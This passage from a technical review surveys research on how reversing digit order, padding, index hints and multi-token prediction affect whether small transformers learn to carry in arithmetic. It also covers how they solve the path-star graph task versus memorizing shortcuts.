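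Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested reversal and zero-padding separately in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. They trained GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, from random starting weights on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. Zero-padding extended both factors to five digits and the product to ten. The table shows accuracy on new products when the network had to write the answer directly.

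| Digits in each factor | Usual format | Padding only | Reversed product only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 8% | 73% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 59% | 2% | 100% |

In Shen and colleagues' tests, reversal alone was enough for three-digit factors but did almost nothing for five-digit ones. Padding helped more on the larger numbers, presumably because it keeps each digit in the same place, so the network doesn't have to find it. Only reversal and padding together solved every case. Testing reversal only on five-digit factors without padding would therefore have missed its benefit.

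The perfect score at five digits can't be due to memorization, since the training set contained less than 0.0002% of the possible pairs. In the usual format, the network did well mainly on small numbers, where training covered over 10% of the combinations, and Shen and colleagues point out that those scores could reflect either memorization or understanding. When the network was trained with both changes on factors of up to 15 digits, its accuracy was at least 99% for factors of up to 12 digits and 84% when both had 15. These tests used no numbers longer than those in training. A version trained on up to 20 digits did poorly on the larger numbers.

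*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) also found that reversal improved accuracy on several of the answer's digits, which it attributes to better carrying. When only the last digit of the multiplier varied, both the reversed and the usual digit order worked well. A network doesn't necessarily learn digits in the order it writes them, as *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found for products (see the next section).

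### Carry chains longer than any in training

Longer sums add the problem of finding the right digits. In 4567 + 5433, the last digits of the two numbers are five tokens apart, but in a sum of 50-digit numbers they are 51 apart. A network that has learned to look back a fixed distance will pick the wrong digit when the numbers get longer.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues labeled matching digits with the same letter, called an index hint, so that the network can find the digits it needs by their letter. The sum 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and its reversed answer is b1a9. Without hints, their networks did no better than chance on sums at least five digits longer than those in training.

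When networks were given hints, digit order made a large difference on sums with long carry chains. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks for each training length and tested them on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. Networks that wrote answers in the usual order failed, but most of those that wrote them in reverse solved the sums almost perfectly once the training sums extended beyond 40 digits. Random training sums almost never contain a carry chain of ten digits or more, so the reversed networks must have combined short steps into chains longer than any they had seen. This is strong evidence that reversal can help a network learn the rule.

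Changing the training examples also worked. Zhou and colleagues first chose the length of the carry chain, with every length from zero to the full number equally likely, instead of drawing both numbers at random. Networks trained on these sums generalized to the hard carries even when they wrote the answer in the usual order. Reversing the answer or including enough long carries therefore removes the shortcut that random examples allow in the usual order.

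### Digit order and position encodings

Later studies trained networks to add much longer numbers, but they usually changed several things at once. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained networks of 25 million parameters on 30 million sums with 1 to 40 digits. The best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. It used reversed numbers, index hints and a position encoding called FIRE. A position encoding gives a transformer information about where tokens are, and with FIRE the network learns how attention should depend on the distance between tokens. During training, the networks received randomly spaced position numbers from a range large enough for the longest test sums.

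They then removed or replaced these features one at a time. The reversed format generalized better than the usual one with all four position encodings they tested. But FIRE with the usual format did about as well as RoPE, another common encoding, with the reversed format, so the choice of encoding could matter as much as digit order. Accuracy with FIRE and the usual format declined beyond 60 digits. Removing the index hints prevented length generalization with every encoding. With two of them, networks without hints did poorly even on new sums of the lengths they were trained on.

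In the reversed format, mistakes were about equally common with and without a carry, which suggests that carrying was no longer the main difficulty. In a separate test without hints, networks trained on ten-digit numbers often failed on 11-digit ones because they used digits next to the ones they should have added. Reversing the answer makes the digits easier to add once the network has found them, and hints and position encodings help it find them.

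Accuracy on longer sums also depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Ten networks that differed only in their starting weights all reached nearly zero training loss and were perfect on new sums up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Training loss and accuracy at the lengths seen in training therefore could not identify which networks would succeed at 100 digits. The 98% figure comes from the best of these ten.

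"Reversed" also doesn't always refer to the same format. Shen and colleagues reversed only the answer, while the 2024 study also reversed the numbers being added, which changes the input order as well as the target order. *Position Coupling* (2024) combines reversed products with zero-padding and a position scheme designed for arithmetic, so its success can't be credited to reversal alone.

### Writing out the steps

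Reversing the answer gives the model a record of the carries without making the target longer. Writing out the calculation before the answer records them more explicitly. Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on a format listing the digit sum and carry at each step needed 2,000 examples to reach perfect three-digit addition, less than half as many as with reversal. With a more detailed version, it needed 1,000. Both formats use many more tokens per example, so they are better suited to cases where examples are scarce and computation is plentiful.

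In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained a network to write out the steps of an addition without reversing the final answer. For 4324 + 139, the network first adds 4 and 9, records a 3 and a carry of 1, and copies the problem without its last digits. It repeats this until no digits remain, then writes 4463. Each step mostly copies the one before, with small changes, so they used a position encoding known to help transformers copy long strings.

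A network with 150 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, reached 98% accuracy on 100-digit numbers. Its accuracy on long sums still varied with the random seed, though Hou and colleagues found less variation than in the 2024 study of index hints. The result shows that the final answer doesn't have to be reversed if the network can calculate from the last digit before writing the answer.

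### Training on the network's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to add without index hints, special position encodings or written steps. The model had 14 million parameters and no position encoding. It first trained on two million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, all reversed. It then answered 50,000 sums one digit longer and trained on its own answers. By repeating this process, adding one digit per round, it reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits.

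Learning addition in the usual digit order was harder but still possible. A network that started with sums of up to ten digits got worse after a few rounds because its mistakes became training targets. Many wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in their batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, the network was still more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

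Digit order therefore affected how much protection from errors the process needed. But the sums were random, so the 98% score in the usual order doesn't show that the network learned to carry over any distance. By the same calculation as before, a model that looks only four pairs ahead would get more than 99% of random 70-digit sums right. Testing the network on the long carry chains from the 2023 study would show whether it did learn this.

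The table shows how much these experiments changed besides digit order.

| Experiment | Training length | Test length | Final answer | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | Over 40 | 50, longest carries | Reversed | Index hints |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 1–40 | 100 | Reversed | Index hints, FIRE, randomized positions |
| Hou and colleagues, 2024 | 2–50 | 100 | Usual | Written steps, encoding suited to copying |
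| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 1–16 | 100 | Reversed | Training on own answers |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 1–10 | 70 | Usual | Training on own answers, length filter |

### A test without generation

When a network writes digits in sequence, the order determines which earlier digits it can use. Fenn and Moscato (2017), in *Target Curricula via Selection of Minimum Feature Sets*, tested whether order matters even when a system produces all the digits at once. They trained Boolean networks, which are circuits of simple logic gates, by changing connections at random and keeping changes that reduced the loss, until the circuit made no errors on the training examples.

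Order entered only through the loss. A circuit got credit for one output bit only if all the bits before it in the chosen order were correct on every training example. Fenn and Moscato tried random orders of the output bits in five-bit addition and measured how well each agreed with the order from least to most significant. They used the correlation

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs of bits that come in the same relative order in both lists, and Q is the number that come in opposite orders. The value is 1 for the same order and −1 for its exact reverse. They trained five circuits for each of 50 orders at each of the 11 possible values of τ, and repeated this for a range of training set sizes.

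Compared with training on all the bits equally, training from the least to the most significant bit (τ = 1) improved accuracy on new sums the most. The reverse order lowered accuracy by about as much, and orders with τ near zero made little difference. This supports the idea that starting from the least significant digit is itself useful, beyond making the earlier digits available to read. Once a circuit contains gates that compute the carry from a low bit, it can reuse them for the next bit.

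The result is especially relevant to memorization because the circuits were trained until they fit their examples perfectly. The order of the targets affected which of the many possible circuits the search found, and therefore how well it worked on new sums. However, the problem was tiny, and the search procedure was very different from neural network training.

### Length generalization in 2026

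*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that work on transformers has reached two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. The Neural GPU, an older design from 2015, could go much further on binary arithmetic, and a few training runs reached 2,000 digits. But every trained network failed on some highly regular problems with only a few digits. For this design too, accuracy on long random numbers was therefore weak evidence that the network had learned a complete rule.

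Small transformers that write answers directly still have trouble with longer sums. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), six designs trained on one- to eight-digit addition all got every token right at those lengths under teacher forcing. At nine digits, an ordinary transformer got 58.6% of tokens right and one of the new designs got 68.1%. By 32 digits, all six averaged between 14.9% and 16.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing digits. The share of fully correct answers would be even lower.

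Researchers still treat digit order as part of the task's difficulty. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests ordinary and reversed addition separately because carries move in the direction of writing only when the digits are reversed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers still struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without index hints.

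That study instead uses looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, so a longer problem can get more computation. If the number of loops always rises with input length during training, a new version of the old problem can arise. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites evidence that looped models fail less often when training removes this correlation. It also reports that the best of several improved transformers and recurrent networks scored only 64.5% on binary addition in a length-generalization benchmark.

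## Does a network trained on reversed digits learn to carry?

A network that adds correctly in the reversed format may carry from column to column, as children learn to do, or it may reach the same answers another way. Accuracy on new sums can't distinguish between the two. The order in which the network learns the digits during training and the computations inside it afterward are better evidence.

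In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues found that networks learned the digits in the opposite order from what the school method would suggest. A network that acquired that method would presumably learn the last digit first, because that digit needs no carry, and then work upward.

### The highest digit comes first

Researchers trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on one million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The answer appeared either in the usual order or reversed, as 0471. Throughout training, they measured how often the network got each digit wrong.

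In both formats, the network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. In the reversed format, it therefore learned the last token of the answer before the first. The network also converged faster in the usual format.

Halfway through training, the network trained on reversed digits worked more like it was estimating sums than adding column by column. Its answers were off by hundreds early on, but by about 20 or less after 60,000 steps. A child who has only partly learned to carry tends to make the opposite mistake, getting the last digit right and the higher ones wrong.

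The pattern held with other random seeds, reversed input numbers and scrambled output digits, and in networks of 20 and 100 million parameters. Writing out the column sums before the answer, as in 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19), cut training from about 60,000 steps to 1,000. The network still learned the thousands digit first, but then learned the other three almost together. With two other position encodings, it learned the three higher digits but still had a high error rate on the units digit after more than two million steps.

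### What a single digit reveals about the answer

Zhao and colleagues explain this order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent.

The thousands digit is easy to predict roughly. The sum averages 1,548 when one of the four numbers starts with 0, and 2,448 when that number starts with 9. Knowing one input digit therefore improves a guess about whether the answer starts with 1 or 2.

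The units digit offers no such clue. If we know that three of the four numbers end in 9, 2 and 2, the last digit of the fourth could still be anything, so the answer is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits, just as it would be if we knew none of the last digits.

They prove that, for numbers drawn uniformly at random, the first digit of an input number has positive mutual information with the thousands digit of the answer, but no single input digit has any with the hundreds, tens or units digit.

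The theorem shows that each input digit is informative about the answer's digit in its own column once the carry out of that column is known. For example, if the column produces no carry, its total is at most 9. A 9 among the four digits then forces the other three and the incoming carry to be 0, so the answer has a 9 in that position.

This suggests that the network may learn to carry from the highest digit down. The thousands digit of the answer is the carry out of the hundreds column. A network that can predict it has a clue to the hundreds digit, and getting the hundreds digit exactly right requires the carry out of the tens column, which is a clue to the tens digit. In the reversed format, the network can't read these carries from the higher digits, because it hasn't written those digits yet. It has to compute the carries internally, presumably with features it developed while learning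 to predict the later tokens.

The theorem describes the clues in the data, but it doesn't prove that training must follow them. Zhao and colleagues also estimated mutual information from the network's predictions and found that it rose to match the mutual information in the data at the same time as the loss fell. This is weak evidence that training follows the clues, because a network that learned a digit in any other way would show the same match.

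### Removing the highest digit

Their interventions are more informative. In the reversed training targets, they replaced the thousands digit with a random one from 0 to 3. A network that works upward from the units should still learn the three lower digits, because those were still correct and came first. But the error on all three stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing among ten digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

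Random targets might have disrupted training in general, so Zhao and colleagues restored the correct targets and left the thousands digit out of the loss. The lower digits again stayed near 90% error, this time for 800,000 steps. In this setup, the network needed training on the highest digit to learn the others, even though the units digit depends only on the last digits of the inputs.

Other interventions fit the top-down account less well. Randomizing the hundreds digit prevented the network from learning the units and left the error on the tens above 20%, as the account predicts. But randomizing the tens digit didn't prevent it from learning the units. The hundreds digit may have supplied enough signal, since a carry from the units can pass through the tens. In the usual format, the network still learned the lower digits when the hundreds digit was randomized, but it took about five times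 as long.

Studies of modular addition support the idea that sums are hard to learn when they give no partial clues. The units digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10, and networks also struggle to add many numbers modulo some q. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) adds training examples in which most of the numbers are zero, so that only a few terms matter. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) instead adds a second target, the same sum modulo a multiple of q. For q = 10, that could be the sum modulo 100, which retains part of the carry. On sums of eight numbers modulo 31, with 100,000 training examples, a network with the second target reached 89.1%, while a baseline without it failed completely.

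### Multiplication and sorting

Mutual information would predict a different learning order for multiplication, because a single input digit is informative about the product's units digit from the start. For example, a number that ends in 0 always gives a product that ends in 0. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the units digit early, while accuracy also spread downward from the highest digit. This happened in both output formats and with other arrangements of the digits.

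In sorting, the networks learned several partial skills at once, and these interfered with one another. When sorting four numbers, a network sometimes wrote numbers that weren't in the list. For 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, it might swap the last digits of the middle numbers and write 6582 and 6689. This kind of mixing affected 6.63% of outputs when the second and last digits of the middle numbers implied different orders, as here, and 3.61% when they implied the same order. The network's error rate on ordinary lists was 1.7%.

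The mixing disappeared when the two middle numbers had different third digits. This suggests that the network copied numbers digit by digit and sometimes switched from one number to the other where their digits matched.

A network can score perfectly on ordinary tests without learning the general rule. Zhao and colleagues trained another sorting network on lists of four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999, most of which have four digits. It soon sorted such lists perfectly, but it sorted fewer than 10% correctly when the four numbers had different lengths, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. It had learned a shortcut that worked on nearly all of its training data.

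### Why did reversal help in one study but not the other?

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues. In 2023, their network learned reversed addition from a few thousand examples, while one trained on the usual order never reached 90% accuracy. Both teams used the same network design, but their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
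|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each sum | 2 | 4, with some runs on 2 and 3 |
| Training examples | Up to 10,000 | 1 million |
| Choice of examples | Balanced by length and number of carries | Uniformly random |
| Main measure | Final accuracy for each amount of data | Error on each digit during training |
| Tests | Random sums, numbers and digits missing from training | Random sums, three sets of unusual sums |

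The different measures may explain part of the conflict. A format can need fewer examples and still take more training steps when examples are plentiful.

The number of operands doesn't explain the order of learning. Networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on sums of two numbers also learned the digits from highest to lowest in both formats. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a separate experiment on reversed sums of two numbers with up to four digits, in which the network also learned the leading digit (the final carry) first and then improved abruptly on the rest.

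More operands might still make reversal less useful. A column of four digits has 40,000 combinations of digits and incoming carry, compared with 200 for two digits, because there are 10,000 ways to choose the digits and the carry can be anything from 0 to 3. A million sums contain each combination 75 times on average, but the network has to learn to add four digits modulo 10 with no partial clues, and reversing the answer doesn't help with that.

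However, adding more numbers also makes the usual order harder. With two numbers, the carry is undecided only when a column sums to 9. With four, Baeumel and colleagues list nine such sums: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. Random digits produce one of these 30% of the time, compared with 10% for two numbers. By this reasoning, reversal should have helped more with four numbers than with two.

Several explanations remain untested. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with 10,000 examples or with balanced carries. They also didn't test the effect of the dollar signs that Lee and colleagues placed only around reversed sums. Training networks on both formats, with sums of two and four numbers and from 1,000 to a million examples, would show whether the amount of data or the number of operands matters more.

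The networks trained on reversed digits eventually learned to add. Zhao and colleagues chose versions that got more than 97% of ordinary sums right and tested them on unusual sums.

| Test | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers that share their first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

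For two numbers, the first test is easier than it sounds, because most columns produce a carry of their own. Sums near a multiple of 1,000 are more revealing. In 890 + 109 = 999, for example, every column sums to 9. The two-number network got about 2% of these sums wrong, while an exact carry procedure would get none wrong. Some of the errors may have come from sampling, since the network drew each digit at random according to its predicted probabilities.

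### Carry circuits in small networks

A network could learn the highest digit first and still end up with an exact carry procedure, so the order in which it learns the digits doesn't show what it computes after training. Researchers can test for a proposed procedure by changing activations inside the network and checking whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network that handles each digit in a separate stream. The network is about 99% accurate but can't pass a carry through more than one column, so it gives 901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001. It has learned a set of partial rules, similar to the one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues found in language models.

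Deeper networks can do better, even in the usual digit order. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both. Early versions failed on long carry chains, so the researchers made these rare cases common in the training data. After that change, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten errors per million problems.

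Researchers found that the accurate addition networks label a column 0 if it can't produce a carry, 1 if it must, and U (uncertain) if its digits sum to 9. An uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the columns from left to right are U, U and 1, so both U columns become 1 and the network can start the answer, 1003, with a 1.

Quirke and colleagues tested this procedure in detail on four networks. When they changed only the activations for the carry that decided a digit, only that digit changed. In a network for five-digit sums, they kept just the 48 of 152 components that their explanation required. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead.

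This is strong evidence of a carry procedure, although it runs from left to right, unlike the one taught at school. It also supports the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that enough long carry chains in training can make reversal unnecessary. The networks couldn't have stored a table of answers, because there are ten billion five-digit problems and they had about ten million parameters.

Two-layer networks in *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also have parts that resemble a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two bits and an incoming carry. One attention head collects information about the previous column while it adds the current one.

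An even smaller network rules out memorization more clearly. In a public challenge, Papailiopoulos asked for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. One entry, *MicroAdder*, got all 10,010 test sums right. Its 57 parameters couldn't store the answers to the roughly 10²⁰ possible sums, so it must compute them, though its score doesn't show how.

### Partial rules in language models

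Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their internal methods look less orderly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3. Each number in the problems fit in a single token, so the models produced the whole answer at once and digit order played no role.

They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as whether one of the input numbers falls within a certain range. No single neuron identifies 158, but together they make it the most probable answer.

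Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. In a model they could follow through training, the heuristics already explained most of its arithmetic early on. They conclude that the models use a set of partial rules rather than a full table of answers or a single procedure.

Later results from other models are broadly consistent with this. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Quirke and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined small lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size, a mixture of stored facts and partial rules. The estimate resembles the approximate stage that Zhao and colleagues saw during training, although their experiments didn't look inside the network.

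### Multiplication needs extra supervision

In multiplication, reversing the digits may not be enough for a network to fit even its training data. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all numbers written last digit first. The network neither memorized its examples nor learned a rule, getting only about 1% of the products right both in training and on new examples. A 12-layer network did no better.

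The errors were concentrated in the middle of the answer. The network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the remaining four. Each digit of a product depends on a running sum:

ĉₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

As in addition, the last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. For the middle digits of the answer, the network has to combine up to four products with a carry that depends on all the lower digits.

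Bai and colleagues found two ways to fix the training. The first, implicit chain-of-thought, starts with training examples that include the written calculation. They removed eight more tokens of the calculation with each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. The two-layer network then got every test product right. The second method added a loss that trained the network to represent the running sum at each digit, which raised accuracy to 99% without any written calculation.

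In the network trained with implicit chain-of-thought, first-layer attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored their products at earlier positions. The second layer then collected the relevant products. A linear probe could read the running sum from this network much more accurately than from the network with standard training. This is good evidence of a carry procedure, though Bai and colleagues reverse-engineered only part of it.

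Standard training can work despite this result, since Shen and colleagues succeeded on five-digit factors with reversal and padding. They also trained their network on short factors, which may have given it easier cases to start from, much as sums with many zeros help in modular addition.

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, since an output digit can depend on input digits far away. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these distances come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei arranged the products of individual binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then solved every test problem, including some with 4,096-bit numbers.

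This network clearly learned a carry procedure, but the setup made this much easier. The grid already contained the products of the individual digits, and training supplied the correct result of every step. Even so, five other designs predicted single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule repeatedly.

The carry rule is therefore simple enough for a very small network. Reversing the digits can make the rule easier to learn, but training can still stall, as it did in multiplication, or produce a method that fails on unusual sums. Whether a network learns to carry also depends on which examples it sees and which intermediate results it has to predict.

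## How can target order reward a shortcut?

In reversed addition, the digits already written help the model because they record the carries. In other tasks, the correct earlier tokens reveal the later ones, so a network can fit most of each target without learning to find the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to isolate this problem.

### One decision and many lookups

In the path-star task, several paths of equal length leave a start node and never meet again. The model receives all the connections between nodes (edges) in random order, together with the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one path. It has to list the nodes from start to goal. Here is a graph with two paths:

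```
      K → B → T
    ↗
  S
    ↘
      R → M → H
```

The model might receive the edges BT, SR, MH, SK, KB and RM, with S as the start and H as the goal. The usual target is S, R, M, H, and the reversed target is H, M, R, S. In the experiments, the node labels are random numbers instead of letters and change from graph to graph, so a label carries no information about a node's place in the graph.

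| Usual order | How to find the node | Reversed order | How to find the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Copy the start | H | Copy the goal |
| R | Trace back from H to S | M | Only edge into H |
| M | Only edge out of R | R | Only edge into M |
| H | Only edge out of M | S | Only edge into R |

In the usual order, only the step from S to R is hard. Two edges leave S, and to choose between them the model has to work back from H through M to R before it writes R. Teacher forcing then gives the model the correct previous node at each step, so every later node takes a single lookup.

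Networks learn such lookups quickly. Once a network predicts M and H with near certainty, the loss on them is close to zero, so they barely affect further training. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut wastes useful training signal. Finding M is the first half of the search for R, and a network that had to predict M from the graph alone would learn to do this by finding the edge into H. A network that already has R learns to follow edges forward instead.

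That leaves only the loss on R, which gives no credit for partial progress. If a network steps back correctly from H to M and then makes a mistake, its answer is no more likely to be right than a guess.

### The exponential-search proposition

Bachmann and Nagarajan state this difficulty as a proposition. Suppose a task requires l steps in a row, and the network has to choose each step from a set C of candidates. One candidate might be "find this node in the edge list and output the token before it", and another might output the token two places before it. Suppose also that changing any single step completely changes the first k tokens of the answer. Then learning the task from those k tokens alone takes time that grows at least as fast as

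|C|ˡ

With ten candidates, there are 10,000 possible combinations of four steps and 10²⁰ combinations of twenty.

The proposition assumes that the network has no head start, such as pretraining that already taught it the right steps or made it likely to repeat one step, which would leave only |C| possibilities. The path must also have more than three nodes, because the middle node of a three-node path is just the node before the goal. Finally, the graphs must be varied enough that the network can't solve new ones from stored answers.

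The assumption about repeated steps is the weakest for this task, because the path-star solution repeats a single step. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this and describe their case as empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof. The proposition explains why a blind search would fail, but it doesn't prove that training is a blind search.

### Perfect in training, guessing on new graphs

Each network was trained on 200,000 graphs of the same shape, with node numbers drawn from 100 values, and tested on new graphs of that shape. The networks were a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the much larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is recurrent. Training continued until the networks fit the training data, with up to 500 epochs for those without pretraining, to rule out late improvement through grokking.

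The table shows the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved. In the third column, the target was only the first node after the start. In the last column, the network trained without the correct earlier nodes.

| Paths × nodes per path | Usual order | First node only | Reversed | No correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
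| 5 × 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With the usual order, accuracy was close to 1/d for d paths, which is what picking a path at random would score. The other two networks did about the same with up to ten paths. With 20 paths, they had trouble fitting even the training data.

The networks gave the right first node for every training graph but guessed on new graphs from the same source, so they must have memorized the first step. With two paths, each answer takes one bit, so 200,000 answers fit in 25 kilobytes. Frozen arbitrary orders also force a network to store random choices, but no rule could predict those choices. In this task, training failed to find a simple rule that does exist.

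The networks also failed to learn a more useful kind of memorization. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a network could ignore the node numbers and memorize where the answer appears in each arrangement of the edge list. The smallest graph has eight edges, which can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, so 200,000 examples contain each arrangement about five times. A table of these positions would have solved nearly every new graph of that size. Since the networks did no better than guessing on new graphs, they presumably memorized answers tied to particular node numbers.

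To test for the lookup shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each network a randomly chosen first node, which was usually on the wrong path when there were many paths. With up to ten paths, the networks followed that node's path to its end at least 95.9% of the time, regardless of the goal. The networks rarely made mistakes after a correct first node, even on paths of 40 nodes, so the failure didn't come from small errors accumulating during generation.

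Training the network on the first node only, with the easy tokens removed from the target, didn't help, so the network wouldn't find the solution from that node even without the shortcut. It also needs the training signal from the rest of the path, and the shortcut removes that signal by letting the network predict the later nodes without learning the solution.

### Reversing the path or hiding the prefix

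Reversing the target removes the hard step, because only one edge leads into each node. All three networks then solved nearly every new graph, but the two without pretraining still failed on graphs with 20 paths. The graphs and answers were the same as before, so the original failure wasn't caused by a lack of information or capacity. As with reversed digits, the new order lets the model write down each intermediate result before it needs it.

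Another remedy, "teacherless" training, keeps the usual order but replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large solved three of the five graph shapes in the table this way. It learned the later nodes first, so it worked back from the goal even though the target ran forward.

The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them. In most of these failures, the network couldn't fit its training graphs. Teacherless training therefore replaced memorization with a learned rule in some cases and a failure to fit in others.

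### Is teacher forcing really to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced both the failure on the original task and the success with reversed paths, using two million training graphs. It then used programs written in RASP, a language for describing computations that transformers can represent, to prove that even a left-to-right transformer can solve the original task.

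The input's layout mattered a lot. When each path's edges stayed together and the question came before the graph, every run succeeded with up to five paths. But this layout allows an easier solution, since the first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list. These runs therefore show that teacher forcing works on an easier version of the problem, but they don't show that it can teach the original search.

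Another change was to pair each graph with several goals, so that a network couldn't associate irrelevant features of the graph with one answer. Ordinary left-to-right transformers trained this way on graphs with three or more paths and fully shuffled edges stopped overfitting but still guessed. An encoder-only transformer, which reads the input and output in both directions, solved the task in nearly all runs when it had enough layers. Memorization was therefore a symptom of the failure in left-to-right networks, since preventing it didn't make them learn the rule.

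The next study found ways to teach it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated new graphs throughout training, so that networks had no fixed set to memorize. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. But small left-to-right transformers could learn the task after any of several changes:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes during training
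- naming a random node on the path in the question, instead of always its end
- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on ordinary path-star graphs

Two of these changes leave the lookup shortcut fully available. For example, if the question names M instead of H, the network can find R with one lookup, but it can still copy the later nodes. Frydenlund concludes that networks need easier versions of the search to build on, and that blocking the shortcut is only one way to provide them.

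This refutes the broad claim that models can't learn the task through next-token training, but it fits well with the narrower claim that the original targets provide too little help with the first step. Under conditions close to the original ones, the fix of naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs, and every fix became less reliable as the graphs grew.

Frydenlund also disputes that the difficulty lies in planning. In one test, networks had to start by matching the first node of every path with its last node, so they didn't have to choose a path. They learned to identify and sort these nodes but usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The hard part seems to be rebuilding a path from shuffled edges.

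### Predicting several tokens at once

If the next token gives too little guidance, multi-token prediction can train the network to predict later tokens too, using extra output layers that predict them from the same prefix. At S, for example, the network has to predict both R and M, and it can't look up M from R because R isn't in the prefix yet.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Training the models to predict one additional token gave perfect accuracy on new graphs after 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. The extra output layers were needed only for training, since all the models wrote their answers one token at a time.

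They then tested whether the benefit came only from blocking the shortcut. In a binary tree, every non-leaf node has two outgoing edges, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Next-token training began to work on these trees and improved with more data, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings.

Huang and colleagues explain this using a simplified two-layer transformer. The next-token signal reaches the first layer through the second, which is still untrained, and this signal pushes the first layer away from the pattern needed to work backward. The extra prediction trains the first layer directly to find the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the edge leading to it. Their proof covers only paths of three nodes, where one lookup is enough, but they saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on a larger graph.

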